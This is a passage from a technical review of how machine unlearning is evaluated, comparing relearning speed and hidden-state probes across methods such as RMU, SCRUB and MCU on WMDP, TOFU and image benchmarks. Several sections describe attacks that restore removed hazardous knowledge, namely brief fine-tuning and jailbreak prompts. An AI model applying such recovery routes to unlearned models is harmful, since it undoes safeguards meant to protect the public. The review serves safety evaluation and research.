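SCRUB recovered about ten times as fast as the retrained networks, but by then it misclassified every retained image. All five training images had the same label, so it had probably just learned to answer "airplane" to everything, and its speed is poor evidence of retention. SSD's result is stronger evidence because it recovered faster than any retrained network and kept most of its accuracy on the other classes. If all 13 runs were independent and unlearning had been perfect, there would be a 1 in 286 chance of the three SSD runs being the three fastest.

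Low similarity did not predict recovery. Amnesiac had by far the lowest similarity in the table and was the only method that never recovered.

SCRUB's results on other datasets differ for more ordinary reasons. Jeon and colleagues chose its learning rate and number of epochs separately for each setting, based on accuracy on the forget set and the test set. That procedure favours outputs that look right and ignores the encoder, so the index can take almost any value. With 20 CIFAR-100 classes to forget, SCRUB got 95% of the forgotten images wrong, yet its encoder revealed as much as the original's. The values for vision transformers also involve dividing by what is probably a small gap, so the −0.846 on ImageNet may reflect the size of that gap more than the effect of SCRUB.

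Different papers also run SCRUB at different strengths, so a score for one network treated with it is weak evidence about another. For one CIFAR-100 class, SCRUB left Jeon and colleagues' ResNet-18 with the same test accuracy as the original, 78.2%. In Dehghani and colleagues' experiments, it lowered accuracy on the retained classes from 80.0% to 71.1%, and its highest excess score was 0.43.

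## Probing the hidden states of language models

A probe that tests whether a language model retains facts has to predict something that means the same for every fact, such as "true", "option B" or the next word of the answer. Each fact has its own answer, so learning one writer's birth year does not help a probe find another's. By contrast, a tester can find out whether an image classifier still recognises dogs by training a probe on some dog pictures and testing it on others.

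A language model also offers far more features to choose from. It splits text into tokens and computes a list of numbers, called a *hidden state*, for every token at every layer. For a question of 50 tokens, a model with 32 layers computes 1,600 hidden states.

### Two early probes

In 2023, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich fine-tuned Llama 2 to forget the Harry Potter books, using text that had generic words in place of the books' distinctive names and terms. When continuing short passages about Harry Potter, the fine-tuned model scored 77% lower than the original for familiarity with the books. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) looked for remaining knowledge of the books. They used GPT-4 to compile 1,239 trivia questions, each with a right and a wrong option, and trained a linear probe at each layer on the hidden state of the last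 token.

The probes did about as well on the unlearned model as on the original when the wrong options were easy to rule out, and slightly worse when they were harder to rule out. In both cases the probes were more accurate than the original Llama 2's own answers. Lynch and colleagues also trained probes without using the right answers, by searching for a direction along which the two options consistently get opposite values. On the easy questions, these probes also did about equally well on both models, though their accuracy varied more between the unlearned model's layers.

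Probe accuracy on the easy questions is weak evidence of retention. Their wrong options were less plausible and less closely related to the books, so a probe could succeed by picking whatever sounds like Harry Potter. That would also explain how the probe beat the model's own answers, since it was trained on such questions. The hard questions are better evidence, but measuring how much their wording gives away would require a model never trained on the books, and the only comparison was with the original model.

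*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) reported the opposite result for a different method. The paper introduced 3,260 multiple-choice questions on biology and cybersecurity to measure hazardous knowledge indirectly, and an unlearning method called RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). RMU trains the model to produce large, random-looking hidden states for hazardous text at a chosen layer, while keeping the states for ordinary text close to those of the original model. On Yi-34B, RMU cut accuracy on the biology questions from 75.3% to 30.7%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell only from 72.6% to 70.6%.

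The researchers then trained a four-way linear probe at each layer on half the questions and tested it on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than guessing, so the researchers inferred that RMU does not merely hide the information. But they also acknowledged that RMU may obscure knowledge more than remove it, because it changes only three layers. Fine-tuning on cybersecurity text also restored the lost performance.

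### Position, layer and label

Both early studies used multiple-choice questions, and Lynch and colleagues read the hidden state at the last token. In these models, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only hidden states at the end of the prompt can reflect the question and all its options. To recover an answer in words, the tester reads the hidden state just before each word of the answer.

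A fact may be readable at some layers and not at others, so testers usually probe all of them. Reporting only the best layer favours lucky results. With about 640 four-option test questions, a probe that only guesses scores 25% on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. The best of 32 independent guessing probes would average about 28.5%. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real inflation is smaller, but a best-layer score slightly above chance may still be due to luck. Testers can avoid this problem by choosing the layer on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

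A probe may also fail because it had too little training data. Training on half of the biology questions gives it about 640 examples, while each hidden state in a typical seven-billion-parameter model has 4,096 numbers. A linear probe can fit that many examples perfectly without learning a rule that works on new questions. A score near chance is therefore informative only if the same probe succeeds on the original model.

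The choice of label decides what else could produce a high score:

| Label | Score from guessing | What can pass for knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| True or false | 50% | Statements that merely sound plausible |
| Letter of the right option | 25% with four options | Wrong options that look out of place |
| Text of the answer | Depends on how varied the answers are | Common answers, or ones from the probe's training data |
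| Membership of the forget set | 50% if balanced | Names and topics in the question |

The letter of a multiple-choice answer can also be harder to read from the hidden states than the answer itself, because the model must first match its answer to one of the options.

### Keeping answers out of the training data

A probe can learn an answer from its own training data if the same fact appears there in different wording. In TOFU, for example, a book title in one answer about an author may also appear in another question about that author. All the questions about an author therefore belong on the same side of the probe's train-test split.

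Deeb and Roger's filtering of the WMDP questions for their relearning experiment would also suit a probe. They used keywords to remove questions that test a skill, such as working out a program's output, since practice on some would help with the rest. They then converted the questions and answers into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, removed any that were too similar to another, and checked by hand that pairs just below the similarity limit concerned different facts. Only 785 of the 3,260 questions remained, and most of the discarded ones were probably harmless.

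Separate facts can share patterns, as those in the TOFU benchmark do, so the tester also needs to train the same probe on a model that never learned the facts.

### A text decoder on every layer

A language model's output layer is a linear map from the final hidden state to a score for every token in the vocabulary. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, used copies of the unlearned model's output layer as probes. They attached a copy to each layer in turn and trained only the copy to predict the words of the forgotten answers.

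A theorem shows how an answer can be present in a hidden state but missing from the output. A language model's word probabilities depend only on the differences between the words' scores. If three words have scores of 1, 3 and 0, adding 2 to each leaves their probabilities unchanged. So if moving the hidden state in some direction raises every word's score equally, information stored along that direction can't be recovered from the output.

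The theorem covers directions that are nearly, but not completely, invisible. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest amount by which a unit step along the direction changes any word's score, apart from a shift common to all words. The information about the answer in the output is then at most $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the answers' average positions along the direction. The information in the hidden state has a lower bound that depends on how widely those positions spread relative to the noise, regardless of the output layer. For example, if the positions follow a normal distribution with variance 4, the noise has variance 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the hidden state holds at least 0.80 nats about the answer and the output reveals at most 0.0004 nats.

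The proof assumes noise that is independent of the text, but an ordinary language model computes its hidden state entirely from the text. The basic point still holds without that assumption, because deleting the dog row from a classifier also hides information that remains in the hidden state. However, the theorem shows only that such hiding is possible. Experiments are needed to show whether unlearning methods do it, and they measure how much a decoder recovers, not how insensitive the output layers are.

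| Benchmark | Model | Material to forget | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Llama 3.2 1B | 400 questions about 20 invented authors | 80 |
| MUSE-News | Llama 2 7B | 100 news articles and 100 questions on BBC news | 20 |
| WMDP-Bio | Zephyr 7B | Biology questions, without the options | About 255 |

The decoders were trained on four fifths of the questions. The score on TOFU was the share of generated answers that imply the correct one. On the news data, it was the overlap in wording between the generated and correct answers, and on WMDP-Bio a language model graded the answers from 1 to 4.

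On TOFU, almost every method leaked more through the hidden states than through the output. On the news articles, three methods cut word-for-word reproduction from 56.3 to 0.3 or less, but decoders at several layers still recovered a substantial part of the text. When asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, three unlearned models answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, while decoders at layer 28, three layers before the last, gave the correct year, 2005, for all three.

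For the news questions as a whole, decoders at the last few layers also scored higher than the models' outputs. But unlearning had not removed much from the outputs. The unlearned models still scored between 38.7 and 53.4, compared with 63.7 for the original, so the knowledge was hardly hidden. The test also had only 20 questions, so each one is worth five points.

Reisizadeh and colleagues built an unlearning method, PARS, which adds a penalty when decoders can read the forgotten text from four chosen layers. If relearning depends on what the decoders read, PARS should slow it. After 75 steps of fine-tuning on some of the news data, the PARS model scored 26.8 for reproducing articles, while the method it extends scored 41.5. (The paper reports a 61% improvement over another method, SAM, but the scores in its table, 26.8 and 41.3, give 35%.) On TOFU, PARS and the method it extends both ended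 at 20.4, although PARS had started lower. The evidence linking relearning to what the decoders read is therefore mixed.

### What the decoder may have supplied

For Llama 2 7B, the decoder has about 130 million trainable weights, and its training starts from an output layer that can already produce English text. It is therefore unclear how many of the answers came from the unlearned model and how many from the decoder's training.

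The decoder may have drawn on other questions about the same author. Reisizadeh and colleagues describe splitting the data by question rather than by author. If they split TOFU at random, then for each held-out question the decoder trained on about 15 other answers about the same author. It could have learned to link the author's name to a birthplace, a genre or a book title, and reused those details in its answer to the held-out question.

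The unlearned model's ordinary language skills can also help the decoder. Each word the decoder writes is added to the text from which the model computes its next hidden state, so a first word that is right by chance may be enough for the model to finish a familiar phrase.

The study used held-out questions, the original model and the unlearned models' own outputs as controls. It does not report training a decoder on a retrained model, although TOFU makes retraining practical, or running a control task with random answers. Without these comparisons, it is unclear how much of the decoder's score reflects knowledge the model retained and how much reflects guessing from common answers and familiar wording.

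Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that standard linear probes can miss what a model has memorised. In their tests on WMDP-Bio, RMU left the model with lower multiple-choice accuracy than two other unlearning methods did (31.2%, compared with 41.6% and 42.5%), but their decoders recovered much more from its hidden states. These decoders are also linear, but they predict words instead of letters, read a prompt without answer options and train on more questions. The grading also gives partial credit, which a decoder might earn by reusing biological terms from its training answers. The decoders may well have found knowledge that the earlier probe missed, but the experiment does not rule out that reused terms explain the result.

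### Information that two models share

A probe on the unlearned model alone does not show whether the information it finds is the same information the original model held. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, compare the two models' hidden states. They divide what the states reveal about a label into four parts. *Redundant* information is available from either model. Two parts are *unique*, one available only from the original model and the other only from the unlearned model. *Synergistic* information is available only when the two models' states are combined, as when one person has a coded message and another has the key.

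Suppose the label is a playing card's colour and whether its rank is high or low, which makes two bits. If the original model's features show both and the unlearned model's show only the colour, one bit is redundant and one is unique to the original. With $B$ for the original model's features, $U$ for the unlearned model's and $Y$ for the label,

$$I(Y;B)=I_{\text{unique}}^{B}+I_{\text{redundant}},\qquad I(Y;U)=I_{\text{unique}}^{U}+I_{\text{redundant}}.$$

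Goel and colleagues call the redundant part *residual knowledge* and the part unique to the original model *unlearned knowledge*. To estimate residual knowledge, they train a linear probe on each model's last layer and penalise disagreement between the two probes. The estimate is the probes' improvement over guessing, as in the Information Difference Index.

The label is whether an example belongs to the forget set. The table shows results in bits for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU. The last column is the sum of the two estimates.

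| Method | Unlearned knowledge | Residual knowledge | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Retrained | – | 0.002 | – |

(Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on retained data. SimNPO is a simpler variant of negative preference optimisation.)

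The ranking was the same for Gemma and Qwen models. Residual knowledge also correlated positively with the success of two attacks, with reported correlations of 0.60 to 0.71 for fine-tuning on harmless text and 0.45 to 0.56 for removing a direction from the hidden states. These correlations were higher in every case than those of a membership inference attack.

However, the estimates are inconsistent. By the first equation, the sum is the information in the original model's features, which does not depend on the later unlearning method. It should be the same in every row, but it rises from 0.63 to 0.89 bits. This 0.26-bit spread is nearly as large as the 0.33-bit range of the residual estimates.

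The label is a deeper problem because, as with randomly chosen images, the original model has little reason to represent forgotten and retained authors differently, apart from their names, which a probe could memorise. A retrained model receives the same names and has trained only on the retained authors, which should make the two groups easier to tell apart. Its near-zero result is therefore surprising. RMU's low score is also surprising, because RMU is designed to make the hidden states for forgotten text unusual.

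Recognising that a question is about a forgotten author does not require knowing the answer. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only membership and suggest testing for specific sensitive details next.

They also use the two probes to decide when a model should decline to answer. If the probes on the original and unlearned models give probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ that a question belongs to the forget set, the risk score is

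$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p_1+p_2)\,(1-|p_1-p_2|).$$

Probabilities of 0.92 and 0.85 give a score of 0.82, while 0.95 and 0.17 give 0.12. Declining risky questions raised the similarity between the RMU model's outputs and a retrained model's from 0.72 to 0.83, where 1 is a match. But computing $p_1$ requires running the original model on every question, so whoever deploys this filter has to keep that model, which still contains the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove.

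### Facts that never reach the hidden states

Deeb and Roger object that even a well-designed probe can miss facts that are still stored in the model's weights. Probes are applied to hidden states, which contain what the model has computed for a particular prompt, so they can't detect a fact that the model never retrieves.

Suppose one layer stores yes-or-no answers about 100 people in a table, as +1 or −1. An earlier layer sends it a signal that identifies the person, multiplied by a number $g$. Normally $g=1$, and the hidden state after the table contains the right answer. If unlearning sets $g$ to 0, that hidden state is 0 for everybody, so a probe there does no better than guessing. A probe placed before the multiplication by $g$ can identify the person, but the hidden state there doesn't yet contain the answer, and training the probe on some people's answers doesn't help it predict the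 others. The table still contains all 100 answers, and setting $g$ back to 1 returns them to the hidden state after it.

In Zephyr 7B, RMU trains parts of layers 5 to 7 and leaves the other 29 of the 32 layers unchanged. It could plausibly work by disordering the signals that later layers receive when the model processes hazardous text, so that those layers no longer retrieve the information they store.

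Deeb and Roger point out that probes on RMU models have low accuracy, yet people can still get hazardous answers from those models with carefully written prompts (jailbreaks). They also ran their relearning test on the Zephyr model that the RMU researchers had released, and it recovered most of its lost accuracy on the held-out questions. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) also found that answers read directly from an RMU model's hidden states were little better than guesses, but brief fine-tuning restored nearly all of the model's former accuracy.

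The jailbreaks also show that a failed probe's result applies only to the prompts tested. A jailbreak changes no weights, and the model computes its output from its hidden states, so when a jailbreak works, those states must contain the information needed for the answer. The probe failed because the tester's prompts did not bring that information into the hidden states. Probing under several kinds of prompt would make the test stronger, although no tester can try every kind.

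## What slow relearning and low probe accuracy leave open

A model may relearn slowly or show low probe accuracy even though its weights still contain information from the forget set. It may also relearn more slowly and show lower probe accuracy than a model retrained without the forget set, which means that the unlearning method removed more than the forget set's influence.

### Slow relearning without forgetting

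Unlearning can leave the weights at a point from which gradient descent converges slowly. Suppose a new linear head learns from two uncorrelated features of equal variance. The loss curves equally in both directions, and gradient descent with the right step size reaches the solution in a single step. Then suppose unlearning multiplies the first feature by 10. The curvature along it rises a hundredfold, so the step size must be a hundred times smaller to avoid overshooting. The error along the second feature then shrinks by only 1% per step and takes about 230 steps to fall to a tenth of its initial value.

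The features still contain all the original information, because dividing the first one by 10 undoes the change. A linear probe trained to convergence would score the same as before. An optimiser such as Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately, would also remove most of the delay. A learning rate that is too low slows every model down and can hide a real difference between the unlearned and retrained models.

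General damage to a network is another cause of slow relearning. In Tran and Woo's experiments with randomly chosen forget sets, networks treated with SalUn relearned slowly, but they had also become poor classifiers. After forgetting 30% of Tiny ImageNet, a ResNet-50 treated with SalUn classified 56.9% of the retain set correctly, compared with 93.0% for the retrained network. On test images, the SalUn network scored 48.6% and the retrained network 54.6%. A network this damaged would probably be slow to learn any new photographs, and training it on images it has never seen would show whether it is.

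### Collapsed models that seem to resist

In the extreme case, a model is too badly damaged for a short relearning test to reveal anything. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) ran the same relearning test on eleven unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned each on 50 documents from the WMDP forget set for five epochs, or about 60 updates, and measured how much accuracy on the hazardous-knowledge questions returned.

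| Unlearning method | Accuracy lost in unlearning (% of original) | Points regained |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 48.4 | 27.4 |
| Adaptive-RMU, a variant | 53.9 | 30.2 |
| Gradient ascent and two others | 55 to 59 | 0.0 to 1.2 |
| Three methods that barely changed the model | −0.5 to 0.6 | −0.2 to 0.6 |

Gradient ascent destroyed the model's ability to process language, which probably explains why it looks far more robust than RMU when judged by the points regained. On the forgotten text, the model's perplexity (*e* raised to the average loss per token) was about 10<sup>72</sup> times the original's, an average extra loss of 166 nats per token. Even on Wikipedia text, perplexity rose roughly a thousandfold. Sixty small updates probably cannot repair such a model, so the test ended before any stored knowledge could show.

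The methods in the last row regained nothing for the opposite reason, since their models had never stopped answering. The RMU model regained about all the accuracy it had lost. If the collapsed models scored 25%, as expected from guessing, the original model must have scored about 56%, and RMU had lowered that by 27 points.

Ataee and Triantafillou propose detecting collapse by using the squared gradient to measure how strongly the loss on a body of text depends on each weight, before and after unlearning. On Wikipedia text, these values changed by 11% to 15% in the three collapsed models and by at most 0.5% in the two RMU models. An ordinary test of general knowledge would also have exposed the collapse, because the collapsed models' accuracy on it fell sharply.

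### When recovery is repair

Longer fine-tuning might restore a collapsed model, but much of the gain could come from repairing its general abilities, as with the TOFU model that wrote gibberish after gradient ascent. If a model retrained without the forget set scores 40% on questions about the forgotten subject, a collapsed model that improves from 25% to 38% may have retained nothing from that set.

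Without a retrained model, the tester can track accuracy on an unrelated subject, such as history, during the same fine-tuning. Biology documents do not teach history, so if accuracy on history questions also returns, the fine-tuning must be repairing the model. That would also be a warning, because if knowledge of history survived the collapse, the forgotten biology may have survived too.

### Scrambled features

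Low probe accuracy may mean that unlearning has hidden the answers under noise. Suppose one number in the hidden state is +1 when the right answer is "yes" and −1 when it is "no". Unlearning then adds an unrelated standard normal variable to it, multiplied by a single weight of 10. If a probe can't read that variable anywhere else, it now gets only 54% of the answers right. Setting the weight to zero brings the accuracy back to 100%.

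RMU seems to work somewhat like this, since probes on its hidden states did little better than guessing but brief fine-tuning restored the answers. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for such reversals. They computed the *principal components* of Llama 3.1 8B's internal activations on the forgotten text. These are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. A few components accounted for most of the variation.

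Gradient ascent moved the activations mainly along these dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that movement. Along the minor components, relearning reversed much less. The pattern was similar for RMU and several other methods. In a linearised model, Xiao and colleagues derive the share of the change that relearning reverses along component $k$:

$$\text{share reversed} \approx 1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}.$$

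Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the component, $T$ is the number of relearning steps and $c$ is a constant. This is the exponential decay of the linearised relearning model, with the variance in place of the eigenvalue. If two components have variances of 1 and 0.01 and $cT$ is 3, relearning reverses 95% of the change along the first and 3% along the second.

A probe can also miss information that the model still uses. Gao and colleagues used three methods to make a pretrained vision transformer unlearn one CIFAR-100 class. The model's classification heads were built from the average features of each class. After unlearning, these heads still recognised 53% to 56% of the forgotten class, while newly trained probes recognised only 23% to 25%. The heads are linear too, so a probe with the same weights should have done equally well. The trained probes may have done worse because their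 training minimises the average error over all 100 classes, and a single class has little influence on that average.

### Why too much forgetting leaves a trace

A model is over-unlearned if it relearns the forget set more slowly than models retrained without that set, or if its features reveal less about the set than theirs do. This difference is a trace of the forget set. Suppose a network learns foxes, wolves and deer at the normal speed for new animals but learns dogs more slowly. A network retrained without dogs would learn them at the normal speed too, so somebody must have used dog pictures to make this network learn them slowly.

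Golatkar and colleagues' definition of unlearning counts both directions equally. Suppose the relearning times of retrained models follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and those of unlearned models have the same spread but a mean that differs by $d$. The divergence between the two distributions is

$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The divergence does not depend on the sign of $d$. If retrained models take 20 epochs on average with a standard deviation of 2, unlearned models that average 14 epochs and ones that average 26 both have a divergence of 4.5 nats. In either case, if a model is equally likely to be retrained or unlearned, somebody who knows its relearning time can tell which it is 93% of the time. An attacker who normally guesses that the fastest class to relearn is the forgotten one could guess the slowest instead.

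Slow learning reveals that somebody altered a network, but it reveals which data they removed only if the network learns the forget set slowly and other data at normal speed.

A clearly negative Information Difference Index has the same meaning as a specific delay. If a network places every dog neatly among the cats, as COLA's training encourages, instead of scattering them as a retrained network does, it must have learned which pictures to put there. (An index only slightly below zero may be due to chance.)

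Even ordinary accuracy can reveal over-unlearning. In one of Xiao and colleagues' experiments, an unlearned model gave the right option an average probability of 16.6% on four-option biology questions, while a model with no information about the answers should average about 25%. The set had only 144 questions, so chance may explain part of the gap, but a model that consistently falls below 25% must contain some information about the right answers.

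### Matching a retrained model or resisting recovery

Relearning more slowly than a retrained model may or may not be an error, depending on why the data was unlearned. When a hospital deletes a patient's scan, relearning it either faster or slower than a model retrained without it would be a failure, because either difference would be a sign that the scan was once in the training data.

The retrained model is a less suitable target when the aim is to stop people from restoring a dangerous ability. A language model that has never read about making pathogens may still learn the subject quickly because it knows ordinary biology. Fast relearning helps an attacker equally whether it comes from such related knowledge or from knowledge that unlearning failed to remove, so a developer who publishes a model's weights has good reason to want relearning to take longer than it would in the retrained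 model.

Gao and colleagues take the second position even for ordinary image classes. They count probe accuracy below the retrained network's as an improvement, but acknowledge that achieving it may require less transferable features. For example, a network that resists learning dogs may also be worse at learning wolves.

Tran and Woo want accuracy to be as close as possible to the retrained model's and relearning convergence delay, their measure of slow relearning, to be as large as possible. These aims rarely conflicted in their tests with random forget sets, where the retrained model had the longest delay in nearly every setting. They would conflict if an unlearning method produced a longer delay than the retrained model's.

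Matching a retrained model and resisting relearning for longer than one are both reasonable aims, but only matching is a standard for forgetting. A retrained model contains nothing learned from the forget set, so no model can forget more than that. Extra delay is a security feature, and anyone who claims it should say how long it lasts and against which attacks. The three methods below all aim for resistance, and each looks best on the kind of test that guided its design.

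### Maximising relearning delay

Tran and Woo's method tries to raise both factors in their upper bound on the delay, the loss gap and the condition number. Each update lowers the loss on the retain set, and the method has two further components that they use separately or together. *Gradient ascent* raises the loss on the forget set, with steps a hundredth as large. *Noisy regularisation* replaces each weight $\theta$ with

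$$\alpha\,\theta+(1-\alpha)\,\xi,$$

where $\xi$ is a random number of the kind used to initialise the network and $\alpha$ is 0.9999 for the CIFAR datasets. Tran and Woo intend this to move the network gradually back towards its untrained state, where they expect the loss surface to be harder to descend.

The noise probably contributes little. The algorithm draws a new $\xi$ at every step, so the draws mostly cancel, and their accumulated standard deviation approaches only $\sqrt{(1-\alpha)/(1+\alpha)}$, or 0.7%, of that of a fresh network's weights. In contrast, multiplying by $\alpha$ would by itself shrink the original weights to 37% of their size in 10,000 steps. The component therefore acts mainly as weight decay, which Siddiqui and colleagues also found to increase resistance to relearning.

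On Tiny ImageNet with 30% of the images to forget, the noisy version scored 50.8% on the forget set and 88.1% on the retain set, compared with 47.0% and 93.0% for the retrained network. It also had a long relearning delay, but without the severe damage seen with SalUn. The other measures in this comparison, accuracy and a membership inference attack, use only the network's outputs.

Relearning with Adam on Stable Diffusion was the closest thing to an independent test, and there the noise did not slow relearning. Adding both components to two existing methods gave the fastest relearning in each group, with delays of 517.2 and 506.5, even though the outputs had improved before relearning. With the first method, the share of images generated from risky prompts that contained nudity fell from 41% to 33% after the components were added.

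### Tying the head to the class means

Gao and colleagues designed their method to prevent a misaligned head. After every epoch, they compute the average features of each class, subtract the overall average and scale the results to equal length. The resulting vectors become the rows of the head, which stays frozen while the encoder trains, so unlearning can't succeed just by turning one row away from its class.

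They combined this head with five existing methods. The table shows accuracy in percent after forgetting one CIFAR-10 class. For comparison, the retrained network scored 77.4% on the forgotten class with a probe, 0% on that class at its output, and 94.7% on the retained classes.

| Method | Forgotten class, probe, ordinary head | Forgotten class, probe, class-mean head | Forgotten class, output, class-mean head | Retained classes, output, class-mean head |
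|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 92.5 | 85.7 | 80.7 | 94.3 |
| SalUn | 92.6 | 84.7 | 78.1 | 94.3 |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1 | 68.0 | 54.5 | 91.9 |
| SCRUB | 74.8 | 60.7 | 33.8 | 92.5 |
| UNSIR | 85.3 | 31.2 | 12.9 | 91.8 |

With UNSIR, the probe scored 46 points below the retrained network, so the features are heavily over-unlearned. Yet the full network still classified 12.9% of the forgotten class correctly, while a retrained network classifies none of it correctly. The head also contains a row computed from the forgotten images, so the model still stores a summary of that class. Deleting the row would fix both problems at the output.

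Gao and colleagues' results are more mixed than their claim that the new head consistently brings probe accuracy below the retrained network's. With the new head, probe accuracy stayed above that level for random labels and SalUn on CIFAR-10, and for four of the five methods when the forget set was 20 Tiny ImageNet classes.

The probe resembles the head that the method trains against, so it is not a very independent check. Gao and colleagues did not test the new head with relearning time, which they considered unsuitable because networks regain forgotten classes so easily. Relearning time would have been informative here because UNSIR changed the network for only three epochs at a very low learning rate. The weights may therefore still be close to the original ones, which usually meant easy recovery in Siddiqui and colleagues' experiments.

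### Changing the minor components

Xiao and colleagues based their method, *minor component unlearning* (MCU), on their finding that relearning mostly reverses changes along dominant components. Before computing the unlearning loss, they subtract the parts of each activation that lie along the average activation and the strongest principal components. They removed 32 directions for cybersecurity and 8 for biology. The loss then acts mainly on the minor components.

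They tested MCU with Deeb and Roger's relearning test. The table shows accuracy in percent on the held-out fifth of the questions. The original model scored 57.6% on cybersecurity and 64.0% on biology.

| Unlearning method | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity, with MCU | Biology | Biology, with MCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 54.6 | 53.9 | 49.8 | 48.7 |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8 | 52.0 | 58.8 | 57.5 |
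| RMU + CIR | 50.5 | 43.3 | 47.6 | 39.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 37.2 | 31.6 | 29.7 | 26.4 |

(MLP Breaking makes the outputs of certain layers as unlike the original ones as possible. CIR removes the most common directions from each weight update.)

MCU lowered recovery in every pair, but only a little when used alone, and most of the resistance in the last row comes from CIR. The held-out sets were also small (about 41 and 29 questions), and Xiao and colleagues chose the number of removed directions partly by the accuracy after relearning. In their full results, they also replaced MCU with SAM, a training method that favours weights where small changes hardly affect the loss. This gave a better score on cybersecurity, 28.5%, but on biology it gave 31.4%, slightly worse than adding nothing.

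A control supports their explanation. Removing 32 random directions instead of the dominant ones left cybersecurity accuracy at 37.6%, about the same as without MCU.

They also tried a second attack, which trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations. Held-out accuracy on cybersecurity reached 35.8% without MCU and 28.7% with it. This is evidence that the resistance doesn't depend on one relearning objective. But both attacks, like Deeb and Roger's test, can miss facts hidden one by one. That is a real possibility here, because Xiao and colleagues argue that minor components mostly hold information specific to individual examples.

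Neither attack reads answers directly from the hidden states. A probe would be a natural addition because MCU deliberately puts little pressure on the dominant components, where the answers may still be readable. Jailbreaks and reduced numerical precision can also revive forgotten knowledge, but Xiao and colleagues leave them for later work.

### Reading the two results together

Using both tests narrows the possible explanations if the tester compares each result with those of several retrained models. In the table, "faster" and "higher" mean outside the range of the retrained models' results. Each example is a model whose contents are known.

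| Relearning | Probe accuracy | Example | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster | Higher | The original model with one row of its head deleted | Retention is likely. Never-seen examples can rule out a model that learns everything faster. |
| Faster | Not higher | Answers buried under noise from a single weight | The weights may hold information that the probe cannot read. The model may also learn everything faster, or the probe may have trained poorly. |
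| Not faster | Higher | The original encoder with one feature stretched tenfold | The features make the forgotten class easier to separate than retraining does, which suggests retention. Slow relearning may come from poor training conditions or damage. |
| Not faster | Not higher | Another retrained model | Neither test has found retention. If both results are within the retrained range, they are consistent with successful unlearning. If relearning is clearly slower or the probe clearly lower, the model is over-unlearned or damaged, and may still hold hidden information. |
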